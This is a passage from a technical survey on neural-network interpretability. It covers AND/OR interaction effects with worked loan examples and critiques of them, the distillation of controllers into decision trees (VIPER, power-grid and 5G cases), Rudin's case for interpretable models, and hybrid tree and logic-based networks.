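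Each such relationship is an *interaction*. An AND interaction adds a fixed amount to the output when all of its variables are present. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "sit down and take it easy", where "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". Masking any one of them removes the effect. An OR interaction adds its amount when at least one of its variables is present. In a film review, for example, either "boring" or "disappointing" may be enough to lower the score.

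Like TREPAN, the method only queries the network, so it reveals nothing about the hidden units. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) regard this as a strength. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, they argue that interactions recur in different networks while individual neurons do not, so interactions may be the more fundamental description of what a network has learned.

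### The effect of an AND interaction

Let v(S) be the network's output when only the variables in the set S are present. v(S) must be a single number, so for classifiers the research group usually uses the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class.

Ren, Li and colleagues measure the AND effect of a group with the *Harsanyi dividend*, which comes from game theory:

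w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over all groups T contained in S, including the empty group and S itself, and |S| is the number of variables in S. For two variables, this is w(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

An easier way to compute the same numbers is to start with the empty group and work up to larger ones, subtracting from each group's output the numbers already assigned to the smaller groups inside it. The table shows this calculation for a loan applicant who has a steady income (A), a clean record (B) and collateral (C), with "no" as the baseline for each.

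| Present | Network's output | Sum of effects of smaller groups | Effect of this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A, B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 3 | 6 | −3 |

Three effects are left: 3 for C, 3 for A with B, and −3 for all three together. The −3 corrects for double counting and isn't a penalty for having all three. Collateral is worth 3, and so is income with record, but an applicant with all three still scores only 3.

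Adding up the effects of all groups inside S always gives v(S), because each effect is defined as the part that was still missing. The formula leads to the same result. In the sum of effects, the output v(L) of a smaller group L appears once for every group that lies between L and S, with a sign that alternates as variables are added. If S has m more variables than L, there are "m choose k" groups with k of them added, so the coefficients of v(L) add up to

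Σ (−1)ᵏ (m choose k) = (1 − 1)ᵐ,

which is 0 unless m = 0. Every term except v(S) therefore cancels. No other set of AND effects would work, because at each step upwards the output leaves only one possible value for the new effect. Zhang's group calls this property *universal matching*.

This argument also holds when v is not a neural network. AND effects can exactly reproduce a table of 1,024 random numbers, for example, though nearly all of the effects would be large. An exact match to a network's outputs is therefore informative about the network only if it takes just a few effects.

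The *Shapley value*, a popular measure of how much each input variable contributes to an output, divides each AND effect equally among the variables involved. For the loan applicant, A gets 3/2 − 3/3 = 0.5, B gets the same, and C gets 3 − 3/3 = 2. These values add up to 3, but they don't show that income and record help only together.

### An equally exact account with ORs

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, define the effect of an OR interaction as

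w_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N∖T)

for any group S that is not empty, where N∖T means that all variables except those in T are present. This is the AND formula with the roles of "present" and "masked" exchanged. It also reproduces every masked output, provided that one adds up the effects of all groups with at least one variable present.

For the same loan applicant, the OR effects are 3 for "A or C", 3 for "B or C", and −3 for "A or B or C". With only a steady income (A), the first and last effects apply, so the score is 3 − 3 = 0. With only collateral (C), all three apply, so the score is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. The effects also give the correct score in the other six cases.

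The two accounts correspond to two ways of writing the same rule, since "C, or (A and B)" is logically equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)". But to a reader, the AND effects suggest two routes to a loan, while the OR effects suggest two requirements, each of which collateral can satisfy.

Li and Zhang use both AND and OR interactions. They split the network's output into one part for ANDs and one for ORs, choosing the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of all effects. They also allow a small error on each masked output, for example 5% of the difference between the outputs on the intact and fully masked inputs. Including ORs can make the explanation much shorter, since a single OR over ten variables would take 1,023 AND effects to express.

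For the loan network, however, minimising the total doesn't settle whether there are two routes or two requirements. Both accounts total 9, and no mixture of ANDs and ORs has a lower total. An even blend of the two, with six effects of size 1.5, also totals 9, so the criterion doesn't even settle whether there are three effects or six.

Real networks have the same problem. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the search for the best split twice on the same language model, BERT, and the same sentence, changing only the starting values. Just 21% of the 100 strongest interactions from each run appeared in both, and these differences came entirely from the search.

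Chen and colleagues propose extracting interactions from several networks together and favouring those that all the networks share. They report that this increases the overlap between networks. This is a reasonable way to choose among equally good explanations, but if the method selects interactions because they are shared, the selection itself produces part of the agreement.

### Building the interaction and-or graph

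Ren, Li and colleagues turn the AND effects into a graph for one input. They run the network on every masked version of the input and compute all the effects. They then remove weak interactions one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal adds least to the squared error over the masked versions. The remaining effects keep their original values. Refitting them would reduce the error, but the researchers argue that the new numbers would lose the meaning that the Harsanyi dividend gives them.

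On the loan network, this procedure first removes the −3 for A, B and C together, because that makes only one of the eight outputs wrong. What remains is "3 for C, and 3 for A with B", which is how a person would state the network's rule. The pruned graph is easier to read, but it gives 6 instead of 3 for the intact input, which is the applicant it is meant to explain.

They measure how much a pruned graph still explains with the ratio

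R = Σ|w(S)| / (Σ|w(S)| + |Δ|),

where the sums run over the remaining interactions and Δ is the difference between the network's output on the intact input and the sum of the remaining effects. For the pruned loan graph, R is 6/(6 + 3) = 67%. The ratio can be misleading because it ignores the masked inputs. A graph that kept only "A with B" would give the correct score of 3 for the intact input and reach R = 100%, although it would be wrong on three of the eight versions.

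They also adjust the baseline values to reduce the total size of the effects. Each baseline starts at the variable's average, or at black for images of digits, and for the tabular data it may move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Universal matching holds for any baseline, but some of the graph's simplicity comes from choosing baselines that make it simple.

The next step is to find groups of variables that occur in several interactions and give selected groups their own AND nodes. Ren, Li and colleagues select the groups by *minimum description length*, which means looking for the set of nodes that gives the shortest overall description. The description consists of a list of the nodes and the interactions written in terms of those nodes. Nodes that strong interactions use often get shorter codes. The algorithm repeatedly adds the group that shortens the description most per variable,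 and stops when no group shortens it further or when the best candidate occurs in only one interaction.

In the full loan graph, A and B occur together in two interactions. Adding a node for "A and B" roughly halves the description length, and the interaction between all three variables becomes a combination of that node and C. The root adds up the effects of all interactions present. Ren, Li and colleagues call the root a "noisy OR", but unlike the OR nodes in the part and-or graph, it doesn't select one of its children.

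They found that between 10 and 100 interactions were enough for most of their networks. Some of the graphs showed plausible reasons for the networks' mistakes. In one sentence that a network wrongly classified as ungrammatical, the words "she was" had a negative effect, although they are correct English.

The graphs are also sensitive to word order. In a network that rates sentiment, the group "just, not, very, smart" had an effect of −0.7 in "it's just not very smart" and 3.6 in "it's not just very smart". The group "not, very, smart" had identical effects in "it's just not very smart" and "he is just not very smart". These effects had to be identical, because the two sentences become the same input once everything except those three words is masked. Ren, Li and colleagues nonetheless take the match as a sign that such groups are basic elements of the network's inference.

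### Tests with known answers

To check whether the method finds the right interactions, Ren, Li and colleagues applied it to functions whose interactions they knew. One example is y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each variable is 0 or 1. Each product is an AND, because it equals 1 only if all its variables do. For an input with m known interactions, they took the m strongest interactions the method extracted and divided the number in both sets by the number in either.

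The overlap was 1.00 for these functions, as it had to be, because each function is already a sum of ANDs and only one such sum can match every masked output. The result confirms that the program computes the formula correctly.

In a harder test, Ren, Li and colleagues wrote ten functions with ANDs and ORs of conditions such as "x₁ > 0", and trained two kinds of five-layer network to reproduce each one from 100,000 random examples. The overlap between planted and extracted interactions was 0.97 for one kind and 0.98 for the other. The best of the older measures they tried, the Shapley interaction index, reached 0.87 and 0.90.

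This is better evidence, and the result was not guaranteed. In the loan network, the correction for double counting is as strong as the two planted interactions, so ranking by strength could not separate them. In the trained networks, such corrections must usually have been weaker, perhaps because the log odds can keep rising when an input satisfies several conditions at once. Still, the functions had only eight variables and consisted of the kind of logic the method is meant to find.

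Ren, Li and colleagues also compared how well different methods reproduce the masked outputs. They measured *unfaithfulness* as the squared difference between the network's output and the sum of the effects present, averaged over all masked versions. The Shapley–Taylor index in the table assigns effects to groups of up to two or three variables. The first three rows are for a five-layer network with shortcuts between its layers, and the last is for a recurrent network that rates the sentiment of sentences.

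| Data | Shapley value | Shapley–Taylor, up to 2 | Shapley–Taylor, up to 3 | AND effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 51.4 | 38.8 | 60.5 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| TV commercials | 130.8 | 236.0 | 252.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Bike sharing | 7,953.9 | 5,219.8 | 5,045.8 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sentiment | 15.8 | 4.05 | 2.50 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |

The last column contains only rounding error. There is one AND effect for every masked output, so the effects match all the outputs by definition, however the network works. The Shapley value has only one number per variable and was not designed to predict masked outputs. On the loan network, its values of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 have an unfaithfulness of 0.75, while the AND effects have exactly 0. A fairer comparison would prune the graph until it had as many numbers as the method it is compared with.

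### How many interactions are needed

Zhang, Ren and Lou provide the broadest test of whether a few interactions are enough. They tested four image classifiers, the 3D-shape classifier PointNet, and language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families with 0.5 to about 14 billion weights. Each input had ten variables, or nine for the 3D shapes. They looked for the AND and OR effects with the smallest total size that reproduced the network's output on every masked version of the input, to within 2% of the average difference between its outputs on the intact and fully masked inputs.

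With ten variables there are 2,048 possible effects. The average number that exceeded the tolerance ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model, and did not noticeably rise or fall with model size. Zhang, Ren and Lou then kept only the 100 strongest effects and added a constant to compensate for the rest. This reproduced the masked outputs with an R² of 0.997, which means it accounted for almost all of their variation. If the 1,024 outputs were random, 100 numbers could not describe them this accurately.

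It is less clear how much of this is due to logic in particular. The ten single variables and the 45 pairs alone provide 55 AND effects, and a smooth function may need little more than that. Fitting other simple formulas with 100 adjustable numbers to the same outputs would be a useful control. Even when the fit is nearly perfect, 79 interactions among ten words are a lot for a person to take in.

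"Every masking" here means every masking of ten chosen parts of the input. For the image classifiers, Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks and masked only the ten with the highest average activation, leaving the other 15 visible. For text, they picked ten meaningful words or phrases by hand. The R² therefore measures fidelity only on masked versions of one input, and it doesn't show how the network would classify a different photograph.

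### Why there might be so few

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023), Ren, Gao and colleagues set out to prove that well-trained networks have few strong interactions. They assume that very large groups of variables have no effect, that the average output rises as more variables become visible (*monotonicity*), and that it doesn't collapse when some are masked. Zhang, Ren and Lou later reduced the conditions to two, monotonicity and *smoothness*. One checks them by averaging the output over all versions of the input with k variables present. This average must rise with k, and the size of its steps may change only gradually.

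For the loan applicant, the average is 0 with no variables present, 1 with one, and 3 with two or three, so it never falls as variables are added. But the changes between its steps are abrupt, as one might expect with only three variables.

These conditions limit the sum of the effects of all groups of a given size. They don't directly limit the number of strong effects, because large positive and negative ones could cancel. The theorem therefore includes a number η, the share of the total effect size that remains after cancellation within each group size. The smaller η is, the more strong interactions the theorem allows. Zhang, Ren and Lou could not derive η, so they measured it. It was above 0.1 for 96.6% of the inputs to language models and for 86.9% of the images. But one can compute η only after finding the interactions, so the theorem establishes only that interactions are few if the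 conditions hold and the effects do not largely cancel.

Ren, Gao and colleagues checked monotonicity on 1,000 sentences with three language models. They used ten words as variables, which gives 1,024 possible AND interactions. An interaction counts as strong here if it is at least 5% as strong as the strongest one.

| Model | Monotonic inputs | Strong interactions, monotonic inputs | Strong interactions, other inputs | Average upper bound |
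|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29.1 | 42.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.7 | 79.7 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.2 | 65.9 | 184.2 |

The bound is four to seven times higher than the actual numbers, and inputs that violate monotonicity also have few strong interactions, so something other than these conditions must contribute to the sparsity.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also describe functions for which interactions are not sparse, and parity is the clearest case. If the eight-input parity network from the DeepRED experiments outputs 1 for odd and 0 for even, all 255 groups of inputs have a non-zero AND effect, and the largest effect has a magnitude of 128. Yet that network combines its inputs in pairs, so a network with an orderly internal structure can still need many interactions to describe its output.

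Noise in the network's output is a more practical problem. The effect of a group of ten variables is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so independent noise in each output becomes 32 times larger in the effect. The effects of large groups are therefore unreliable, which is one reason to allow a small error in the fit.

### Transfer between inputs and networks

Zhang's group itself raised the most obvious objection in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023), which is that an interaction effect might be "just a mathematical transformation" and not something the network has learned. Li and Zhang reasoned that meaningful interactions should recur across inputs of the same class and across networks trained for the same task, and should usually push the output in the same direction.

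Their tests supported these claims. For each class, a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong interactions in a typical input. Between 50% and 95% of one network's strong interactions were also strong in another network, and the overlap was higher for the strongest interactions. For randomly chosen groups, the overlap was less than 5%. An interaction had the same sign in more than 80% of the inputs where it was strong (the lowest possible value is 50%).

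As one would expect, the networks' interactions also became less consistent from one input to the next when Li and Zhang gave some training examples random labels or added noise to the inputs. When they coloured all birds blue and all backgrounds red, networks trained to tell the two apart relied mostly on single patches and had few interactions between patches. If the interactions were purely an artefact of the formula, they would probably not change with the training data in such sensible ways.

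Random groups are too weak a baseline, however, because most of them contain about half of the variables, while strong interactions tend to be small. With ten variables, there are only 55 groups of one or two, so two networks whose strong interactions are mostly small will share many of them by chance. Random groups of the same sizes as the strong interactions would have been a better comparison.

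More recent results are similar. Zhang, Ren and Lou found that a list of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the strong interactions in photographs of people with glasses and 68.7% of those in 3D models of motorbikes. They also compared two pairs of language models from different developers. The models in each pair shared most of their interactions involving one or two words, but fewer of those involving more words. The comparison only used cases in which both models predicted the same next word, which makes shared interactions more likely.

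Other experiments show less agreement. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two image classifiers of the same design on separate halves of a data set and counted an interaction as generalisable if both networks had it. More than 70% of the effect of single patches was generalisable, compared with about a third of the effect of groups of six patches. Overall, 42.7% of the positive effects and 31.6% of the negative ones were generalisable. Ren, Li and colleagues had earlier compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using a score that is 1 if all effects have the same strength and 0 if the networks have none in common. The five-layer networks scored between 0.25 and 0.40 with ordinary training, and between 0.45 and 0.63 when trained on inputs altered to mislead them.

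Zhang, Ren and Lou interpret interactions that only one network has as signs of overfitting. Consistent with this, they observed that larger groups gain strength late in training, when a network starts to overfit. But Chen and colleagues found only 21% overlap between two searches on the same network, so we need to know how much two searches on one network differ before we attribute a difference between two networks to what they have learned.

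### Choosing the variables and the baseline

An account of this kind also depends on what the researcher masks and how. For example, the earlier version of the loan network with two hidden units computes s = A + B + 2C and gives a score of 3 whenever s is at least 2. Suppose half of all applicants have each attribute, and masking an attribute replaces its value with the average, 0.5, instead of "no". With everything masked, s is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, so the score is already 3. For the applicant who has all three attributes, no masking lowers it. The account then consists only of the constant 3, which is exact and as sparse as possible but contains no reason for the approval.

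The baseline also changes how a rejection is explained. If an applicant has none of the three attributes and the baseline is "no", masking changes nothing, so no effect explains the refusal. If the baseline is "yes", lacking both income and collateral has an effect of −3, as does lacking both record and collateral, and lacking all three adds 3 back. This explanation is useful, but the researcher's choice of baseline determines which question it answers. Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best baseline remains an open problem.

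Masked inputs can also be unlike anything the network saw in training. To mask part of a motorbike, Zhang, Ren and Lou moved all the part's points to the centre of the object. The network's output on such shapes, as on TREPAN's less realistic generated inputs, may be a poor guide to how it treats real inputs.

The choice of variables is partly limited by computation, because each additional variable doubles the number of times the network must be run. Ren, Li and colleagues needed only 0.02 seconds per input for a small network on census data, about as long as computing Shapley values took. But 20 variables require about a million runs, and 25 require 33.5 million. To mask all 25 blocks of an image, Zhang, Ren and Lou had to merge neighbouring blocks into 13 variables. For a long document, each variable would have to be a whole paragraph, and the method would no longer show interactions between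 words.

All of these tests come from Zhang's own group. Because there is so much freedom in choosing the variables, baselines and thresholds, it would be especially valuable for other researchers to repeat the tests with these choices fixed in advance.

The group's claims vary in strength. Ren, Li and colleagues call their graph "the unique faithful explanation", but the OR account of the loan network shows that this is true only among sums of AND effects with a fixed baseline. Zhang, Ren and Lou more carefully describe their method as a projection of whatever the network computes onto the space of interactions, and concede that the result is "not fully equivalent to the true function". On that reading, an interaction reliably summarizes how the output responds to a particular set of maskings, but this doesn't establish that the network computes anything corresponding to it.

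## The case for letting the readable model decide

A bank that decides loans with a neural network and shows applicants a tree has to keep checking that the tree describes the network correctly. This check is unnecessary if the tree itself makes the decisions. When the tree rejects someone who has neither collateral nor a steady income, those two facts are the reasons for the rejection, whatever the network would have done. The bank can then judge the tree by how well it decides loans, not by how closely it matches the network. The rules may still be unfair or inaccurate, and people may still misread them.

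Some researchers train a network, distill it into a readable model and deploy that model instead of the network. Others train a readable model directly, so they have no network to explain.

### Copying a controller with VIPER

Policies are harder to copy than classifiers because each action affects which states come next. Suppose we record a network balancing a pole on a moving cart and train a tree on its actions. The first time the tree pushes the wrong way, the pole leans further than it ever did under the network, and the training data has no example of how to recover. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one mistake, and one may be enough to lose control.

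An older algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), deals with this by collecting states from the tree's own runs. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), DAgger runs the current policy, adds the new states to the old ones, and retrains on all of them. The network supplies the right action for each state, including states it would never have reached on its own.

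DAgger treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) show why this is a mistake in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. In a version of their example with numbers added, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from either end. A door nine steps to the left leads to a reward of 33, the right end gives 32.5, and the left end gives nothing. The best policy is to walk left and take the door. An agent that always walks left agrees with this policy in 10 of the 11 places it visits but misses the door and gets nothing, while one that always walks right agrees in only one of the 11 places it visits and gets 32.5.

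Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore takes into account what a wrong action costs. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and let V(s) be the same total if the first action is also the network's. The cost of an action is then

V(s) − Q(s, a).

On average, these losses add up over a run of the tree to exactly the difference between the network's reward and the tree's. In the corridor, walking past the door loses 33 in reward. Walking right loses nothing at first, because the agent can still turn round, and 0.5 at the last step.

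VIPER then draws its training states with probability proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

the cost of the worst action available. If the worst action costs 8 points in one state and 0.1 in another, the first state appears 80 times as often in the data for the next tree. VIPER repeats this for many rounds and keeps the best tree. The weight is cruder than the true cost because it assumes the worst possible mistake. In the corridor it would not single out the door, since trying to leave where there is no door also ends the run with nothing. It helps more in a game like Pong, where little depends on the paddle while the ball is far away.

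The table compares the trees with the networks they were distilled from. The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible, and the sizes include both tests and leaves.

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

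On Atari Pong, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score, so the weighting made the tree about ten times smaller. The tree also had an advantage over the network, which played from the screen image. The tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, which a separate step had to supply.

Even so, few people would read a tree with 769 nodes from top to bottom. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* argues that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes the more basic objection that if no tree of reasonable size can approximate the network well, the distilled tree will perform badly, even though a different tree might have solved the task.

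### What can be proved about a tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. In simplified Pong, the ball moves in straight lines, and the tree divides the possible situations into regions and assigns one action to each. The conditions for the tree to lose then become a long list of linear inequalities, and a standard solver can search for a starting position that satisfies them.

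The tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, yet the solver found a starting position from which it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two ways, by adding one test at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

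The original network did not fail from that starting position, so the copying had introduced the fault. But nobody could say whether the network had other faults, because the same kind of proof was not feasible for it. A company that deployed the repaired tree would know more about its controller than one that kept the network, because a proof about the tree is of little use if the network is still the controller.

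The researchers had no exact model of Atari Pong, so they checked a weaker property, how far the inputs can change before the tree changes its action. This took under three seconds per state. On a comparable network, Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

The proofs depend on their assumptions. The solver proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Although the tree and the network both had perfect scores, neither was stable in the engineer's sense of settling at the upright position. Bastani and colleagues had to train a new tree on a controller from classical control theory to get that property.

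### Distilled controllers in 2026

The power-grid tree from Dmitruka and Freivalds has 100 leaves and a maximum depth of 18 tests. It matched its network's first choice in only 78.3% of test states, but picked one of the network's top three choices in 99.9%. The tree kept the grid running for an average of 4,728 of a possible 6,048 five-minute steps, compared with 3,884 for the network, and its average reward was 23% higher. A forest of 100 trees distilled from the same network matched the network's first choice in only 63.3% of states, but kept the grid running just as long as the single tree.

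Dmitruka and Freivalds also measured which inputs each controller depends on. The network relied mainly on power line loads, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. This difference would be a serious fault in a tree meant to explain the network, but it is acceptable in one that runs the grid, and Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that operators think about switching in terms of connections anyway. Relying on connections is still dangerous because the same connections may call for a different action when the electrical load changes. In one test episode, the tree briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend adding safety filters and a cautious fallback before using such a tree on a real grid.

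The tree may also be small because the task is easy. A single leaf covers 89.6% of the sampled states and always reconfigures the same substation. A controller that does this whenever the grid is under stress would have been a useful baseline, but the only baseline in the experiment was doing nothing.

When a distilled tree is too large to read, one can try to shrink it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, tried three methods on trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The first cuts the tree at a maximum depth, and the second stops splitting nodes where one action already dominates. The third counts how often the controller uses each node, removes a batch of the least used ones and runs the smaller tree. If the reward falls too far, it puts the nodes back and tries half the batch. This check is necessary because a rarely used node may be the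 one that prevents a crash.

The starting trees already varied a great deal in quality:

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah reached 96% of its network's score and this one only 56%, but VIPER's network was much weaker. If the two simulations are comparable, the tree with 56% runs better. A percentage of the teacher's score can make a tree look better than it is if the teacher was weak.

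Pruning usually left the reward nearly unchanged at first and then caused a sharp drop. The third method did best on most tasks. In a version of the lunar lander with continuous controls, it cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. An intermediate tree with 126 leaves scored only 163.5. Scores varied widely between episodes, so some of these differences are probably noise, and the method may sometimes keep a change because of a lucky run. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as their measure of readability and acknowledge that they have not tested this measure on people.

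In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) distilled controllers for 5G mobile networks and tested them on an indoor network with 14 phones. One controller decides when a phone should switch to a neighbouring cell. Experts first grouped the raw measurements into five named concepts, such as the signal quality of the target cell, and a small neural network learned to compute each concept as a number between 0 and 1.

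During training, a rule's conditions each have a degree of truth, and the rule multiplies them. If "the target signal is strong" holds to degree 0.9 and "the target cell has spare capacity" to degree 0.2, their AND holds to degree 0.18. Training adjusts the conditions and the weight of each rule until the output matches the network's. The method then drops the weak rules and compiles the rest into a plain table. In one run, a phone switched cells if any of these held:

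- the target signal exceeds the current one by more than 0.12, and the target cell's load is below 0.47;
- the current signal is below 0.32 and the target signal above 0.58;
- service degradation is above 0.50, the target signal above 0.63, and the target cell's load below 0.42.

Lu and colleagues tested a controller made of if-then rules, which earned 87% of the original network's reward. Replacing the rules with a neural network that used the same five concepts did no better, so the if-then form did not lower the reward. A second controller, which divides radio capacity among three kinds of traffic, uses short formulas instead of rules and earned 78%. A neural network using the same concepts reached 87%, so the readable formulas lost nine percentage points.

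However, these tables rely on neural networks to make decisions. Small networks supply the concepts, and another network estimates the risk of each action and can replace a risky one with a stored action that was safe in a similar situation. Without this replacement step, the cell-switching controller's reward fell to 81% of the original network's, and the delay exceeded in 1% of cases rose from 135 to 265 milliseconds. An engineer who wants to know why a phone switched cells may need to examine the table, the concept networks and the risk network.

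### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for going without the black box in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person relying on it does not know in which cases.

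An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly while relying on different inputs from the model itself. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that they showed only that their own model depended on race. COMPAS might use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, without using race itself. Outsiders cannot easily check because the formula is secret.

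Rudin's argument also depends on a claim about accuracy, because if complex models made better decisions, a court or hospital might reasonably accept a worse explanation in return. She says that for tabular data with meaningful features, complex models often have little or no advantage once someone has prepared the data well. On records from Florida, a list of three rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

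She expects such models to exist because, when many different models are about equally accurate on a data set, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding it may take more computing time and more knowledge of the field than training a network. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

The evidence on distillation supports part of this. In NeuroRule, for example, short rules learned directly from patients' records were often as accurate as short rules extracted from a network. But TREPAN's trees were usually more accurate than trees grown directly from the labels, so training a network first can help even if only the tree is used afterward. This is compatible with Rudin's argument, because she objects to using black boxes to make decisions, and here the network is used only to train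 the tree.

### Networks already in use

Replacing a network does not explain the decisions it already made. Suppose the bank withdraws its loan network and adopts the rule "approve anyone with a steady income and a clean record". Someone with a clean record whom the network refused last year could read the new rule and still not learn that the network would have approved them if they had offered collateral. An auditor, a court or an engineer investigating an accident has to examine the model that made the decision.

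An imperfect proxy can still be valuable for finding out what to check in the original model. The tree extracted from the diabetes forest pointed to a harmful pattern, which the researchers then confirmed in the forest. Rudin is right that the tree alone would not have been sufficient evidence.

### Images and text

Rudin's claim about accuracy is much weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing by itself. A tree that tests raw pixels has to build every useful feature from them. Even a soft decision tree trained on a network's probabilities made about four times as many errors on handwritten digits as the network. No if-then model comes close to large language models at writing text. For images, Rudin suggests a neural network that classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training examples. Such a network can show which parts it compared,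 but its measure of similarity is learned and hard to read.

*Neural-backed decision trees*, which Wan, Dunlap and colleagues introduced in *NBDT* (2020), are a different compromise that keeps almost all of an image network and replaces its last layer with a tree. That layer normally has one list of weights for each class, and a class scores highly if its list fits the features the earlier layers found. The method groups classes with similar lists, then groups the groups, until it has a tree with all the classes at the bottom. Each inner node gets the average of the lists below it. At each node, the model compares the features with each child's list and turns the results into probabilities. Further training adjusts the network so that images tend to follow the path to their class.

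There are two ways to read the result, and they can give different answers. Suppose the root gives a photograph a 55% probability of showing an animal and 45% of showing a vehicle. Among the animals, cat and dog get 50% each, and among the vehicles, car gets 90% and truck 10%. Following the more probable branch at each step gives a single chain of decisions, which leads to an animal. Multiplying the probabilities along every path requires the whole tree, and it favors car, at 40.5%, over cat and dog, at 27.5% each.

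Wan and colleagues report that their trees match or exceed the accuracy of the networks they start from on standard image collections, including ImageNet. The trade-off is that the nodes are hard to read. A reader can see that the model chose "animal" before "cat", which helps to locate a mistake. But although the tree makes the decision, each choice compares hundreds of numbers that an ordinary network has already computed. Even the name "animal" is a person's guess at what the classes below the node have in common.

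### Training a network to suit a tree

*Tree regularisation*, from Wu, Hughes and colleagues in *Beyond Sparsity* (2018), also changes the network's training, but leaves the network in charge. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (average number of tests in a tree that copies the network),

so the network avoids behaviour that only a large tree could copy. The number of tests does not change smoothly as the weights change, which rules out ordinary gradient descent. Wu, Hughes and colleagues therefore train a second small network to estimate the number from the main network's weights, and use the gradient of this estimate.

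If each attribute in the loan network is present half the time and independently of the others, the tree that tests collateral first uses 1.75 tests on average. A network that uses only collateral needs a tree with one test. With the penalty, training therefore favours dropping the route through income and record if that raises the prediction loss by less than 0.75λ, so a large λ makes the tree shorter by changing which applicants the bank approves.

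The method was designed partly for medical records, and at small tree sizes it gave better predictions than the usual penalties on large weights. But the network still makes the predictions, and the tree only approximates it. A hospital would have to make its predictions with the tree to get the full benefit that Rudin argues for.

### Networks built from ANDs and ORs

Another approach is to give a network units that can turn into logical operations, so that after training one can write the network itself as rules. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, work with networks that have one layer of ANDs followed by one layer of ORs. Each input is 1 for true and −1 for false, and a unit is on if

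Σ wᵢxᵢ + δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

is positive. Setting δ to 1 gives an AND and −1 an OR. With two inputs and weights of 6, the second term is −6 for an AND. The sum is 6 if both inputs are true and at most −6 otherwise. For an OR, the second term is 6, and the sum is negative only if both inputs are false. The loan network needs one AND unit for income and record, another for collateral, and one OR unit to join them.

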